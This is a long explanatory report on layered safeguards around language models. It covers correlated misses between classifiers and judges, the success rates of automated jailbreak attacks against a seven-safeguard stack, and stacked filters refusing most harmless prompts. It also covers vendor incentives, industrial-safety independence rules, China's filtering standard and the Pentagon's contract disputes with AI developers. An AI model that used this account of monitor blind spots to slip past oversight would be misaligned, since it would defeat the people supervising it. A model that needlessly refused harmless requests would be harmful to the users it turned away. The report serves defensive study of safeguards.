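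Yang also did not show that the rules and the judges are independent. The study found no detectable correlation between them, but each pair had only 7 to 14 joint misses on the strict count, so a weak correlation could easily go unnoticed. Yang set two statistical tests for independence before collecting the main set of verdicts. None of the four rule-and-judge pairs passed the stricter test. All four passed the looser one, which required only a correlation below 0.3, but Yang didn't accept this as proof because a pair of judges whose errors clearly overlapped also passed. No attacker in the study adapted to the checks, so a score near 2 doesn't guarantee protection against someone who knows the rules and writes a command that none of them matches.

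### Seven safeguards around one model

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, argue that people use "failing together" for three different things:

- **Shared weak spots.** An attacker can get the same harmful request past each safeguard, using a separate prompt for each.
- **Joint misses.** One prompt gets past both safeguards. The formula above describes this case.
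- **Breaches of the whole stack.** The attacker works against all the safeguards as the deployer has assembled them.

Two safeguards can share a weak spot without failing on the same input. For example, one prompt for a bomb recipe may get past a filter for odd-looking text and another may get past a classifier for harmful subjects, but neither prompt gets past both. Alotaibi and Ahmed admit that an earlier version of their work measured shared weak spots but described them as failures on the same inputs.

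The researchers put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an older open model with weak safety training. Two were filters on the surface of the text, two were probes on the model's activations, and one was an 8-billion-parameter guard model. Another was an extra instruction to refuse harmful requests, and the last was a method that generates replies to several altered copies of the prompt and follows the majority. Automated attackers given information about each safeguard then tried to get answers to 100 harmful requests, and the researchers repeated the whole process three times.

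#### Shared weak spots

The researchers first measured how much two runs would agree with no safeguard. They attacked the unprotected model repeatedly and recorded which of the 100 requests succeeded each time. Successes correlated between runs at 0.620 on average because some requests are easier to get answered than others. The failures of two safeguards would have to correlate above that level before the safeguards themselves could be considered a cause.

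None of the fifteen pairs without the guard model had a correlation clearly above the comparison average of 0.620. Their correlations ranged from 0.488 to 0.646. Five exceeded the average, but by at most 0.026, and the three estimates behind that average ranged from 0.564 to 0.658. Without the comparison, a correlation of 0.6 would have looked like strong evidence of a common weakness. Accounting for how easily each request succeeded against the unprotected model reduced the average correlation from 0.585 to 0.171.

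The safeguards still failed on many of the same requests, so they weren't independent. A deployer suffers the same damage whether the safeguard or the request caused the failure.

#### Joint misses

To measure joint misses, Alotaibi and Ahmed gave the same 800 prompts to all seven safeguards. One text filter and one probe had a correlation of exactly 1 because neither blocked a single prompt. Two disabled filters would have the same correlation, so it doesn't prove that the safeguards share an identical blind spot. Four of the safeguards let nearly every prompt through, while the guard model blocked 786 of the 800.

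A deployer that measures overlap should therefore also run the prompts with no safeguard in place. If a guard's results match the results without it, the guard has no effect, and its correlation with other guards means little.

#### Breaches of the whole stack

Because the guard model was so dominant, the researchers also attacked a stack of the other six safeguards. Attackers succeeded on 57% of requests, compared with the 47% predicted by combining the six separate results. The best single safeguard of the six let through 65%, so adding the other five gave less than half of the predicted improvement. The researchers also tested four pairs, and no pair did better than its stronger member alone.

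A repeat of the experiment used Llama 2, a model with stronger safety training. Attackers got past the six safeguards other than the guard model on 6% of requests, compared with a prediction of about 1%. With the guard model added, none of 300 attempts succeeded, but so few attacks worked against any combination that included it that the result can't show whether the other six helped.

The guard model's score depended heavily on the attacker. It let through 3% of one attacker's attempts on Vicuna and 19% of another's, even though the second attacker had about a thirtieth of the search budget. A bank that kept only the guard model after seeing the first result would have overestimated how well it was protected.

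Both models are small and old, and the researchers used only one set of harmful requests. They used an automated grader to classify attacks as successful or not, and its results changed in 4.7% of repeated judgments. The exact percentages are therefore a poor guide to how a commercial product would perform. The gap between the results of testing safeguards separately and testing the whole stack is more likely to appear in commercial products too, because it appeared on both models wherever there were enough failures to measure it.

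### Every layer can add false refusals

A stack lets a harmful request through only if every layer misses it, but one false alarm is enough to refuse a harmless request. If two guards each wrongly block 1% of harmless requests and their false alarms never depend on each other, the pair blocks

$$1-(1-0.01)^2=1.99\%.$$

In the bank's traffic of 999,000 harmless requests, that means about 19,880 refusals instead of 9,990. If the two guards wrongly block the same requests, the number stays at 9,990. Ideally, the guards would miss different harmful requests and wrongly block the same harmless ones, but the bank can't count on both.

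The stack of seven safeguards refused far more harmless prompts than the safeguards did one at a time. Vicuna on its own refused 8 of 100 harmless prompts. When Alotaibi and Ahmed tested each safeguard separately, 60 of the prompts drew at least one refusal. The full stack refused 83, including 23 that had drawn no refusal with any single safeguard. The stack also refused 398 of 400 harmless prompts from a benchmark designed to provoke needless refusals.

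The researchers attribute the extra refusals to interactions between the safeguards. Two of the safeguards change the prompt or the model's instructions, so the model and the later checks receive different text than they did in the separate tests. Bedrock Guardrails and Azure's filter mostly block text without rewriting it, so they may interact less. The exception is masking, which replaces details such as names and card numbers with placeholders. If the bank uses it, the developer's classifiers receive the altered message, so the bank should test them on masked messages.

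### Errors that models from different developers share

Most guards now contain a language model, so errors shared by many models matter even where nobody has tested the guards themselves. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers. On a leaderboard hosted by Hugging Face, with 349 models and usually ten answers per question, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance.

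Pairs of models agreed more if they came from the same company or shared a base architecture. Even with both factors accounted for, pairs of more accurate models had more similar errors. This is a problem for deployers, who would naturally choose the most accurate models for both the chatbot and the guard.

Kim and colleagues also found that Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, gave the same answer to more than 99.8% of the questions that both got wrong. This is surprising because they know of no public statement that connects the two models. The agreement may have an innocent explanation, but the published lineages that a deployer compares may be incomplete.

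The 60% figure can't be used in the joint-miss formula. It measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, but two guards that both pass a harmful message always give the same wrong answer. It also doesn't measure how often both guards are wrong, which a bank needs to know.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had models judge other models, which is closer to what a guard does. Nine judges graded written answers to exam questions without an answer key. They gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. With the graded model's accuracy held constant, the correlation between similarity and marks was between 0.35 and 0.65 for every judge.

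In one example, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, used as a judge, accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, but only 67% of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. The Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version of the questions, scoring 51% to the small Qwen model's 41%. The effect also appeared across model families, so a judge from another company can also be too generous to a model that resembles it. But marking exam answers differs from deciding whether a request is dangerous, and the study doesn't measure how many harmful replies such a judge would let through.

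*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports a higher number. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known, and their errors correlated at 0.77 on average. That figure mixes shared mistakes with the difficulty of predicting some events, because the study defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors. Spiro's description of the models as functioning like a single oracle with some noise is therefore too strong.

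### Difficulty or lineage

Two judges can miss many of the same dangerous actions even if they share no training data, base model or developer. Suppose 21% of dangerous actions are hard to recognise, and each judge independently misses a random half of the hard ones but catches all the rest. Each judge then misses 10.5% of all dangerous actions, and both miss a quarter of the hard ones, or 5.25% of the total. This is almost exactly what Yang observed for the two Claude judges. As Yang recounts, Eckhardt and Lee showed in 1985 that differences in difficulty are enough to make independently written programs fail on the same inputs.

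The other possible cause of the overlap is shared lineage, such as a common base model or the same training labels. In that case, the bank can choose a guard from a different family. If the cause is difficulty, changing families won't help much, and the bank would do better with a different kind of check, more information (such as the rest of the conversation), or a human reviewer.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, object that studies of shared errors depend heavily on the baseline the researchers choose. Nikhil Garg is also an author of the Helm study, so this is partly a criticism of his own earlier work. The methods of both Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues make some allowance for how accurate each model is, but not for some questions being harder than others. Jo and colleagues analysed the Helm and Hugging Face answers again with this model:

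$$P(\text{model } j \text{ answers item } i \text{ correctly})=\Phi(a_i\theta_j+d_i).$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the model's ability, $d_i$ is how easy the item is, $a_i$ is how much ability matters for it, and $\Phi$ converts the total into a probability. They then looked for any remaining correlation. Much of the original correlation had disappeared, and for some pairs it had changed from strongly positive to slightly negative.

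The models may still share errors. The researchers couldn't measure a question's true difficulty, so they estimated it from which models answered correctly. In a second experiment, they used only OpenAI's models, which presumably share much of their lineage, and found almost no excess correlation because the method had treated every question the models got wrong together as hard. When the researchers added models from other companies, some of which answered those questions correctly, the correlation among OpenAI's models reappeared. Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement. They can't say whether the Helm models are independent or so alike that the method hides their correlation.

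The same problem limits both studies of safeguards. Yang scored the difficulty of each action by how many of the other layers missed it. Difficulty explained between 32% and 62% of the judges' excess joint misses, depending on which layers went into the score and how "review" was counted. A better measure of difficulty might explain more, so the rest isn't necessarily due to lineage. But some of the share attributed to difficulty could also be due to lineage, since three of the four judges were Claude models and would presumably find many of the same actions hard. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's data, difficulty accounted for 71% of the average correlation on Vicuna but only 34% on Llama 2.

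The best evidence that lineage has a separate effect comes from Kim and colleagues' data. On the Hugging Face questions, after adjustment for accuracy and other characteristics, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 7 percentage points more often than other pairs, and two with the same base architecture about 8 points more often. All the pairs answered the same questions, so difficulty alone doesn't easily explain the difference. These effects are small compared with the roughly 40% agreement among otherwise unrelated models, which fits with Yang's finding that DeepSeek overlapped with the Claude judges about as much as the Claude judges overlapped with each other.

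Choosing a guard that doesn't share the chatbot's lineage is therefore sensible, but it probably won't remove most of the overlap in their failures. None of these studies tested this directly by training the same guard on two different base models, putting each version around a chatbot built on one of those bases, and counting how often guard and chatbot failed together.

The evidence for using different kinds of checks is stronger. Yang's text patterns overlapped far less with the judges than the judges did with each other, and Anthropic's probe and classifier agreed less than two classifiers did. Both results concern how the checks work, regardless of who owns them.

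### In-house classifiers and outside services

None of the studies described here ran a developer's in-house classifier and an outside guard service on the same traffic. Yang used general models with an instruction as judges, Alotaibi and Ahmed built their stack around open models, and Anthropic compared its own probes and classifiers with each other. Many deployers now have both Anthropic's filters and an outside service such as Bedrock Guardrails or Azure AI Content Safety, but any estimate of how much the outside service adds is a guess.

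Anthropic's classifiers don't check for investment advice, so their miss rate for it, $p_1$, is 1. The joint miss rate then equals $p_2$, the miss rate of the bank's own guard, regardless of correlation. Unless the model itself refuses, the bank's guard is the only safeguard for that rule, even though the request passes through both filters.

Overlap matters where both policies cover the same harm, such as help with breaking into a computer system. The overlap test for Bedrock Guardrails would work there too, with the developer's model in place of the unguarded chatbot. It would measure the developer's classifiers and the model's training together, because the bank is protected by both.

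If the bank tests 300 requests and each safeguard misses 10% of them, both should miss the same request about 3 times if their misses are independent, and about 15 times if the correlation is 0.43. The bank could tell those two cases apart, but it would need a much larger set to reliably distinguish independence from a correlation of 0.1, which predicts about 6 joint misses.

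## Who pays for the guard and who owns its maker

A guard's strictness affects the income of both the vendor that sells it and the deployer that uses it. Some of the strongest evidence on how money affects a checker comes from pollution audits in India, where researchers changed who chose and paid the auditors and measured the effect on their reports.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a fast-growing industrial state, introduced a system of private environmental audits. Each highly polluting plant had to hire and pay an audit firm, which visited three times a year, measured the pollution and reported to the plant and the state regulator. The formal safeguards were that the regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certificate.

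Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors were probably skipping some of the measurements.

The researchers worked with the regulator on an experiment at 473 plants over two years, 2009 and 2010. About half the plants, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the others, four things changed:

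1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
4. In the second year, the auditor's pay depended on how closely its readings matched the repeated ones. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half got 52,500.

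Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at plants under the old system. For airborne particles, auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit, but the colleges found 59% above it. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

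The new system cut these false reports by about 80%, but auditors still reported suspiciously many particle readings just under the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new one, so the improvement can't be explained just by more honest firms joining the new system.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower at the plants under the new system than at the others. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Accurate reports changed behaviour mainly where a plant had reason to fear the consequences, and Duflo and colleagues connect this pattern to the regulator's penalties. The regulator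 threatened to close a plant or cut off its electricity in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where the reading was less than one and a half times the limit.

The experiment tested all the changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but the researchers didn't randomize it separately. They also argue that the changes depend on each other. If auditors weren't randomly assigned to clients, one known for leniency would still attract business, and without repeated measurements, an auditor could collect a higher fee without doing more work.

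The old auditors were separate firms that could lose their certification, but that was not enough to keep their reports honest. A plant could still choose a lenient auditor and drop a strict one.

### How far a guard resembles an auditor

When a bank puts a guard around another company's model, the guard is a more independent check on the model's developer because the bank chooses and pays for it, as a house buyer does with a surveyor. The Gujarat problem returns when the guard is meant to protect other people from the bank's own product. If the bank's chatbot gives a customer bad investment advice, the guard that should have caught it was chosen by the bank it was checking.

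Guards also work automatically, so a classifier with the same settings gives the same text the same score regardless of who is paying, whereas an auditor can write down a false pollution reading for one client. A bank that wants leniency has to change a threshold, narrow a rule or buy a different guard. These decisions can leave a record, which makes them easier to audit than an invented reading. But a guard's verdicts normally go to the deployer rather than to a regulator.

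The biggest difference is that a polluting plant gained from a false report, while a bank can lose a lot from a miss. Suppose the guard on the bank's payment agent estimates a probability $q$ that a transfer is fraudulent. Let $L$ be what the bank loses if it lets a fraudulent transfer through, and $C$ what it loses if it blocks an honest one. Blocking is cheaper for the bank when $qL>(1-q)C$, or

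$$q>\frac{C}{C+L}.$$

If a wrong block costs the bank $2 in staff time and a fraud costs it $398, the bank should block any transfer with more than a 0.5% chance of being fraudulent. If the customer bears most of the loss and the bank loses only $8, the threshold rises to 20%, so a transfer with a 10% chance of being fraudulent would go through, although the total loss from a fraud is the same. The amounts are invented, but the calculation shows why the same bank might run a strict guard against fraud and a loose one against bad advice.

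The bank can also make its guard too strict. A customer who mentions suicide while asking about her debts may badly need an answer, but the bank suffers little if its chatbot refuses her. It could suffer far more if a newspaper printed one embarrassing reply. A deployer that pays for its own guard therefore has a reason to make it too strict or too loose, whichever shifts the harm onto someone else.

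### Three grades of independence in industrial safety

Engineers who build safety systems for factories specify independence more precisely. IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic safety systems, such as one that shuts down a chemical reactor when the pressure gets too high. It requires a functional safety assessment and sets a minimum level of independence for the people who carry it out. The 61508 Association's *Functional Safety Assessments* (2019) explains the assessment as a judgement, based on evidence, of whether the system will deliver the required reduction in risk.

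The three grades are a separate person, a separate department and a separate organisation. According to a 1997 text of the standard from IEC (1997), the International Electrotechnical Commission, the grade depends on one of two things. For work such as hazard analysis, installation and maintenance, it depends on how much harm a failure could do:

| Typical consequence of a failure | Minimum independence of the assessor |
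|---|---|
| Minor injury | Person |
| Serious permanent injury, or one death | Person or department |
| Several deaths | Department or organisation |
| Very many deaths | Organisation |

For designing and building the safety system, the minimum independence required depends on the safety integrity level, a grade from 1 to 4 for how reliably the system must work. The minimum follows the same pattern, rising from a separate person at level 1 to a separate organisation at level 4. Where the standard gives two options, the one with greater independence is more appropriate if the design is complex, the technology is new, or the company has little experience with anything similar. Many products built on language models meet all three conditions.

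The 1997 text "highly recommended" these minimums and let a company use a lower grade if it explained why. Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments* reproduces the 2010 edition's table for safety integrity levels, which has the same three grades and labels them the minimum required. Intertek (2026), which sells such assessments and so benefits when companies need outside assessors, says peer review and separate roles inside a company may be enough at the lower levels but often are not at the higher ones.

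A "separate organisation" can be part of the same company. Omron's *Is There Any Correlation Between The Level Of Independence Required* quotes a note in the standard that lets a company use its own specialists if their management and resources are separate from the main development team's. A small company may need to hire an outside firm just to get an independent person.

These grades apply to whoever judges the safety system, and the plant's owner can still run the system. If they were applied to guards, the bank could still run its own filter, but someone else would have to test it. For a chatbot that explains fees, a colleague outside the chatbot team might be enough to do the testing. For a filter meant to stop people from getting help with chemical weapons, the table indicates that a separate organisation should do it. Anthropic, however, does most of the testing of its own classifiers.

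IEC 61508 gives assessors access to everyone involved and to all relevant hardware, software and information. A tester of Bedrock Guardrails gets only the service's responses and can't examine the classifier, so a company could hire a fully separate laboratory and still fall well short of what the standard expects.

However, the grades don't take into account who pays the assessor. The Gujarat auditors were separate companies and would probably have qualified for the highest grade. Even a well-meaning assessor can feel pressure to be agreeable. When findings make the project team defensive, the 61508 Association advises the assessor to consider "a less critical, and more understanding and helpful approach". This may help get engineers to talk openly, but it is risky if the same team decides whether to rehire the assessor.

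### Who owns a share of what

The large platforms that sell guards also own parts of the companies whose models those guards check. In October 2025 Microsoft valued its roughly 27% stake in OpenAI at about $135 billion. Amazon announced in November 2024 that its total investment in Anthropic had reached $8 billion. Google owned 14% of Anthropic, without voting rights, according to court documents reported in March 2025. In November 2025 NVIDIA agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft up to $5 billion. Later funding rounds may have changed the percentages.

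These stakes probably have little effect on any one blocking decision. If Azure's filter stops a reply from an OpenAI model, OpenAI loses at most a tiny amount of revenue, and Microsoft's share of that is smaller still. The stakes matter more for decisions about a whole product, such as whether to publish a bad test result, make a filter compulsory or stop selling a model. Owning shares in several rival developers weakens the motive to favour one of them, but not the motive to keep customers using AI models in general. NVIDIA also has this second motive because it sells the chips.

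Some guard vendors belong to security companies. Cisco agreed to buy Robust Intelligence in August 2024. In September 2025, Check Point agreed to buy Lakera, the maker of Lakera Guard; F5 agreed to buy CalypsoAI; and CrowdStrike agreed to buy Pangea. These buyers make most of their money protecting networks and computers, so they have less reason than a model developer to let a model's answers through. But they have a reason to make threats look serious, because worried customers buy more security.

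A bank can choose a small independent vendor and later find that the vendor has a new owner, as users of one popular testing tool did in 2026.

### OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo

Promptfoo makes software that attacks an AI application with test prompts and reports which ones succeed. A bank could use it to find out what its guard misses, but the software isn't itself a guard because it doesn't stand between the customer and the model. On March 9, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was buying the company and would build its technology into Frontier, OpenAI's platform for AI agents. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026) reported the same day that the companies hadn't disclosed the terms.

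The sale had yet to close when it was announced. By mid-April, Promptfoo was describing the project on its public code page as "now part of OpenAI", so the purchase appears to have gone through. On June 3, OpenAI (2026) told developers it was winding down Evals, its own product for testing models, and recommended Promptfoo as the replacement.

Promptfoo's founders had written that teams at more than a quarter of the 500 largest American companies relied on the tool. In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, Webster and D'Angelo promised to keep it open source and to keep supporting many companies' models. OpenAI now owns a tool that people can use to compare its models with those of Anthropic and other competitors.

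The harm to independence is limited for now. Anyone can read the code, copy it under its permissive licence and run it locally with their own tests. If OpenAI removed a test that its models failed, an outsider could notice and restore it, which would not be possible with a closed testing service. The more likely problem is neglect, because OpenAI now decides which new attacks its paid staff work on first, and its own platform is an obvious priority. There is no sign so far that the purchase has biased any results.

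### How a separate vendor can lose by blocking more

A guard vendor that has no stake in any developer still depends on its customers. Suppose it can sell the bank either of two versions of its guard. The quiet version misses 20% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless ones. The strict version misses only 5% but wrongly blocks 1%. On the earlier example of a million requests, 1,000 of them harmful, they would perform as follows:

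| | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet version | 200 | 999 |
| Strict version | 50 | 9,990 |

The strict version stops 150 more harmful requests but also refuses about 9,000 more honest customers. The bank hears complaints from those customers but may never learn about the 150 requests. A vendor that sells the strict version could therefore lose the contract to a rival with a more lenient guard, even if each of the 150 requests would have emptied someone's account.

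Losing the contract would matter much more to the vendor than losing revenue from blocked requests. Amazon's service charges for the text it checks whether or not it blocks the request. Under that pricing, a vendor that sells only guards loses no revenue directly from a block. A platform that also sells the model loses the revenue from the model call when the guard blocks the input. At a hypothetical price of one cent per call, the platform would lose about $90 more with the strict version than with the quiet one, out of about $10,000 for the million requests.

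Published tests don't show that any guard vendor has loosened its product to keep a customer. But a similar arrangement exists in finance, where companies that issue bonds often pay for their own credit ratings. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia that compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency appeared to have more business at stake.

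Commercial pressure can also make a guard stricter. A bank that buys a guard after a scandal may want the highest catch rate it can find, and a vendor can advertise that rate. Lakera Guard's default setting flagged most of the harmless jailbreak-style requests in Waibl and colleagues' test. A vendor afraid of blocking too much would be unlikely to choose that default. The buyer's latest bad experience may influence the setting more than who owns the vendor.

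### Whether reputation keeps platforms honest

Amazon, Google and Microsoft could reply that they sell models from many developers and have their own reputations to protect. A platform with dozens of models can risk criticising one of them, as Microsoft did when it sold Grok with a warning and a compulsory filter. It would lose far more if customers came to see its whole cloud as unsafe. A small vendor with one big client is less free to annoy that client.

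The Gujarat research gives this reply some support. Duflo and colleagues expect reputation to work better in markets with a few large auditors, and even in Gujarat they found some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more. But they point out that recent American experience suggests even a very concentrated market can't keep reports reliable without a regulator. A few large agencies dominated credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, and their reputations didn't prevent badly inflated ratings.

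Reputation also works only if people can tell whose check failed. When a bank's chatbot gives dangerous advice, the customer sees the bank's name and perhaps the model's, but is unlikely to know which company supplied the filter or who set its threshold. Other banks can't easily learn from the failure unless someone publishes it. Unexplained figures such as Amazon's "up to 88%" don't help them tell a careful guard from a well-advertised lenient one.

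## Laws and contracts that decide who runs the guard

A law or contract can set who must run a filter, what it must block and who may loosen it. Microsoft's contracts require customers to ask permission before removing its filter from OpenAI's models. Governments have taken very different approaches. China requires companies that offer chatbots to filter them under the state's rules. The American defence department blacklisted a developer that refused to lift its own restrictions. The EU places duties on both the developer and the company that builds on the model, but doesn't require either to run a filter.

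### China: companies filter, the state sets the policy

GB/T 45654-2025 is China's national standard for generative AI services offered to the public. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued it as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), and it took effect on November 1, 2025. It applies to the "service provider", meaning anyone who offers the service through a chat window or a programming interface. A bank that builds a public chatbot on Alibaba's Qwen therefore has the same duties as Alibaba does for its own chatbot.

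The "T" in the name means the standard is recommended, not mandatory. But its introduction links the standard to the filing and registration of AI services with the authorities, so a company that ignored it would have trouble getting its service approved.

The bank has to check what users type, using "keywords, classification models, and other means". It must also publish a rule for suspending users who keep entering illegal or "unhealthy" material. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, issued the standard's predecessor, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in 2024. That version set the limit at three such messages in a row or five in a day, while the 2025 version lets the company choose the number. The 2025 version also requires staff to monitor the service and keep up with national policy.

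The 2025 standard specifies a filter for replies only when the model runs on the user's own device, such as a phone. These models need a built-in module that checks the generated text against keyword lists and keeps a log.

#### What the filter has to look for

The policy is a list of 31 risks. Eight concern "socialist core values" and include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system and harming the national image. Nine concern discrimination. The rest cover commercial wrongs, violations of other people's rights, and answers too inaccurate or unreliable for sensitive services such as medical or financial information.

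According to an appendix, the keyword list should have at least 10,000 entries, be updated weekly, and include at least 200 keywords for each of the eight political and social risks and 100 for each kind of discrimination. The category minimums add up to only 2,500, so the company chooses what most of the list covers. The appendix is "for reference", and the 2024 document also only recommended 10,000 entries, so a shorter list wouldn't by itself have failed a company's assessment.

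The bank can't decide that criticism of the state is harmless and let it through. It has somewhat more freedom to refuse questions. The standard requires a service to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to elicit illegal content, and to answer all others. Read literally, that would forbid the bank's rule against investment advice. However, the test method lets a specialised model refuse subjects outside its field, so a banking chatbot could probably decline questions about history.

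The organisations that drafted the 2025 standard include the developers Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek, as well as a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. A deployer that puts its own filter around DeepSeek's model is therefore enforcing a policy that DeepSeek helped to write.

#### Tests for both kinds of error

The standard's test method sets limits on both misses and false alarms, which few vendors do in their advertising. The company builds two sets of at least 500 questions each, one that the model should refuse and one that it should answer, and draws at least 300 questions from each. The model should refuse at least 95% of the first sample and no more than 5% of the second.

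The questions it should answer cover China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, which guards against simply refusing anything political. These questions are deliberately sensitive, so a filter that wrongly refused 15 of them might still refuse very few of a bank customer's questions about fees. A 5% false-alarm rate on the bank's ordinary traffic would be terrible.

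Another test requires that at least 90% of sampled answers contain none of the 31 risks. The standard defines the tested content as the model's direct output, before any other processing, so a deployer can't pass by putting a good output filter behind a badly trained model. A deployer that rents a model and can't retrain it needs one whose developer has already trained it to satisfy Chinese rules.

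The 2024 document required a company that built its service on someone else's foundation model to use one that the developer had filed with the authorities. The 2025 standard has no such clause, but that doesn't mean the authorities now accept unfiled models, because other rules govern filing.

The state leaves much of the checking to the companies. Under the 2024 document, a company could assess its own service or hire an outside assessor, and it submitted the report when it filed. The company's legal representative and the people responsible for the safety and legal parts of the assessment had to sign an in-house report. All the signers could work for the company, and one person could sign in two roles. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, which published the English translation of the 2025 standard, doubts that the authorities can enforce the standard's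 stricter parts, given how fiercely Chinese AI companies compete and how quickly they replace their models.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In the American dispute, the customer wanted fewer restrictions than the developer would accept. The defence department, which now calls itself the Department of War, had used Claude for military operations since 2024. According to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation of Claude* (2026), the dispute arose because Anthropic refused to let its contract authorise mass domestic surveillance or lethal autonomous warfare.

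On February 27 and March 3, 2026, President Trump and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk to national security. They ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026).

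Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, argued for the government that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", according to MeriTalk. This argument has some force, because Anthropic is unelected and a commander can't stop mid-operation to negotiate a supplier's terms of use. But Anthropic's restrictions were meant to check the department, and they wouldn't protect anyone else if the department could remove them itself.

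A bank that controls its guard usually uses it to add restrictions, such as the ban on investment advice. The department instead used its power as a customer to try to remove some restrictions.

### Who controls the classifiers in OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department on February 27, the day the government first moved against Anthropic. The fullest first-hand account is OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published the next day. OpenAI wrote that it keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack, the set of protections around its models, and that it runs and updates the stack's classifiers itself, along with the rest of the stack. It also said it would not supply models without safety training or with the guardrails off.

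Two other terms support this control. The department can use the models only through the cloud, so OpenAI doesn't hand over a copy that the department could run without the classifiers. OpenAI also sends engineers with security clearances, and its cleared safety researchers stay involved.

OpenAI named three uses it won't allow: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The contract language it published is looser. It permits "all lawful purposes" and bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. That clause wouldn't forbid using OpenAI's models in a weapon that the rules allowed to operate without human control.

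OpenAI replied to this worry by saying that the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules as they exist today, so a later change to them wouldn't loosen the contract. But the published passage gives a version date for only one of the rules it names, the directive on autonomous weapons. OpenAI also argued that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the device, which the contract doesn't allow. That makes sense for a drone that has lost its connection, but a model in the cloud could in principle control a weapon with a working data link.

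The classifiers matter more because the contract language leaves these gaps. But a request to match a list of phone numbers to names looks the same whether the people are foreign intelligence targets or American protesters. A classifier that receives only the text would often be unable to distinguish the two cases, which is presumably one reason cleared staff are involved.

The published passages also don't include the clause that gives OpenAI its discretion. OpenAI describes that discretion in its own words, so an outsider can't tell what would happen if a classifier blocked something the department considers lawful. OpenAI could refuse to change the classifier, and the department could reply that it paid for all lawful uses.

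#### Objections and changes

Anthropic had argued that the contracts it had seen from the department wouldn't uphold its two restrictions. Those were earlier drafts, not OpenAI's final terms, but OpenAI still answered the criticism point by point. It claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's, and that other developers had reduced their guardrails and relied mainly on usage policies. OpenAI competes with these developers, and the public can't read the contracts.

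On March 2, OpenAI and the department added wording on surveillance to their contract. The system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", including tracking them with personal data bought from companies. This closes a loophole, since bought data can reveal where someone lives and travels. The word "intentionally" still leaves room for argument about surveillance that is a side effect of something else. The department also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use the service. OpenAI's statement lists no later changes to the contract.

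Anthropic's rival OpenAI also told the government that it should not designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and asked it to offer the same terms to every developer.

### Two courts, two answers

The government had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August the California court ruled for Anthropic and described the government's record as "slim". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the court found the designation invalid under the first statute and held that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking out about the use of AI.

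On September 25 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, voted two to one to uphold the designation under the second statute. The first statute concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a system, while the second covers "any person" who may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product. The majority held that the second statute doesn't require malice, and the dissenting judge disagreed. The majority also rejected the retaliation claim, finding that the department had acted because contract negotiations failed.

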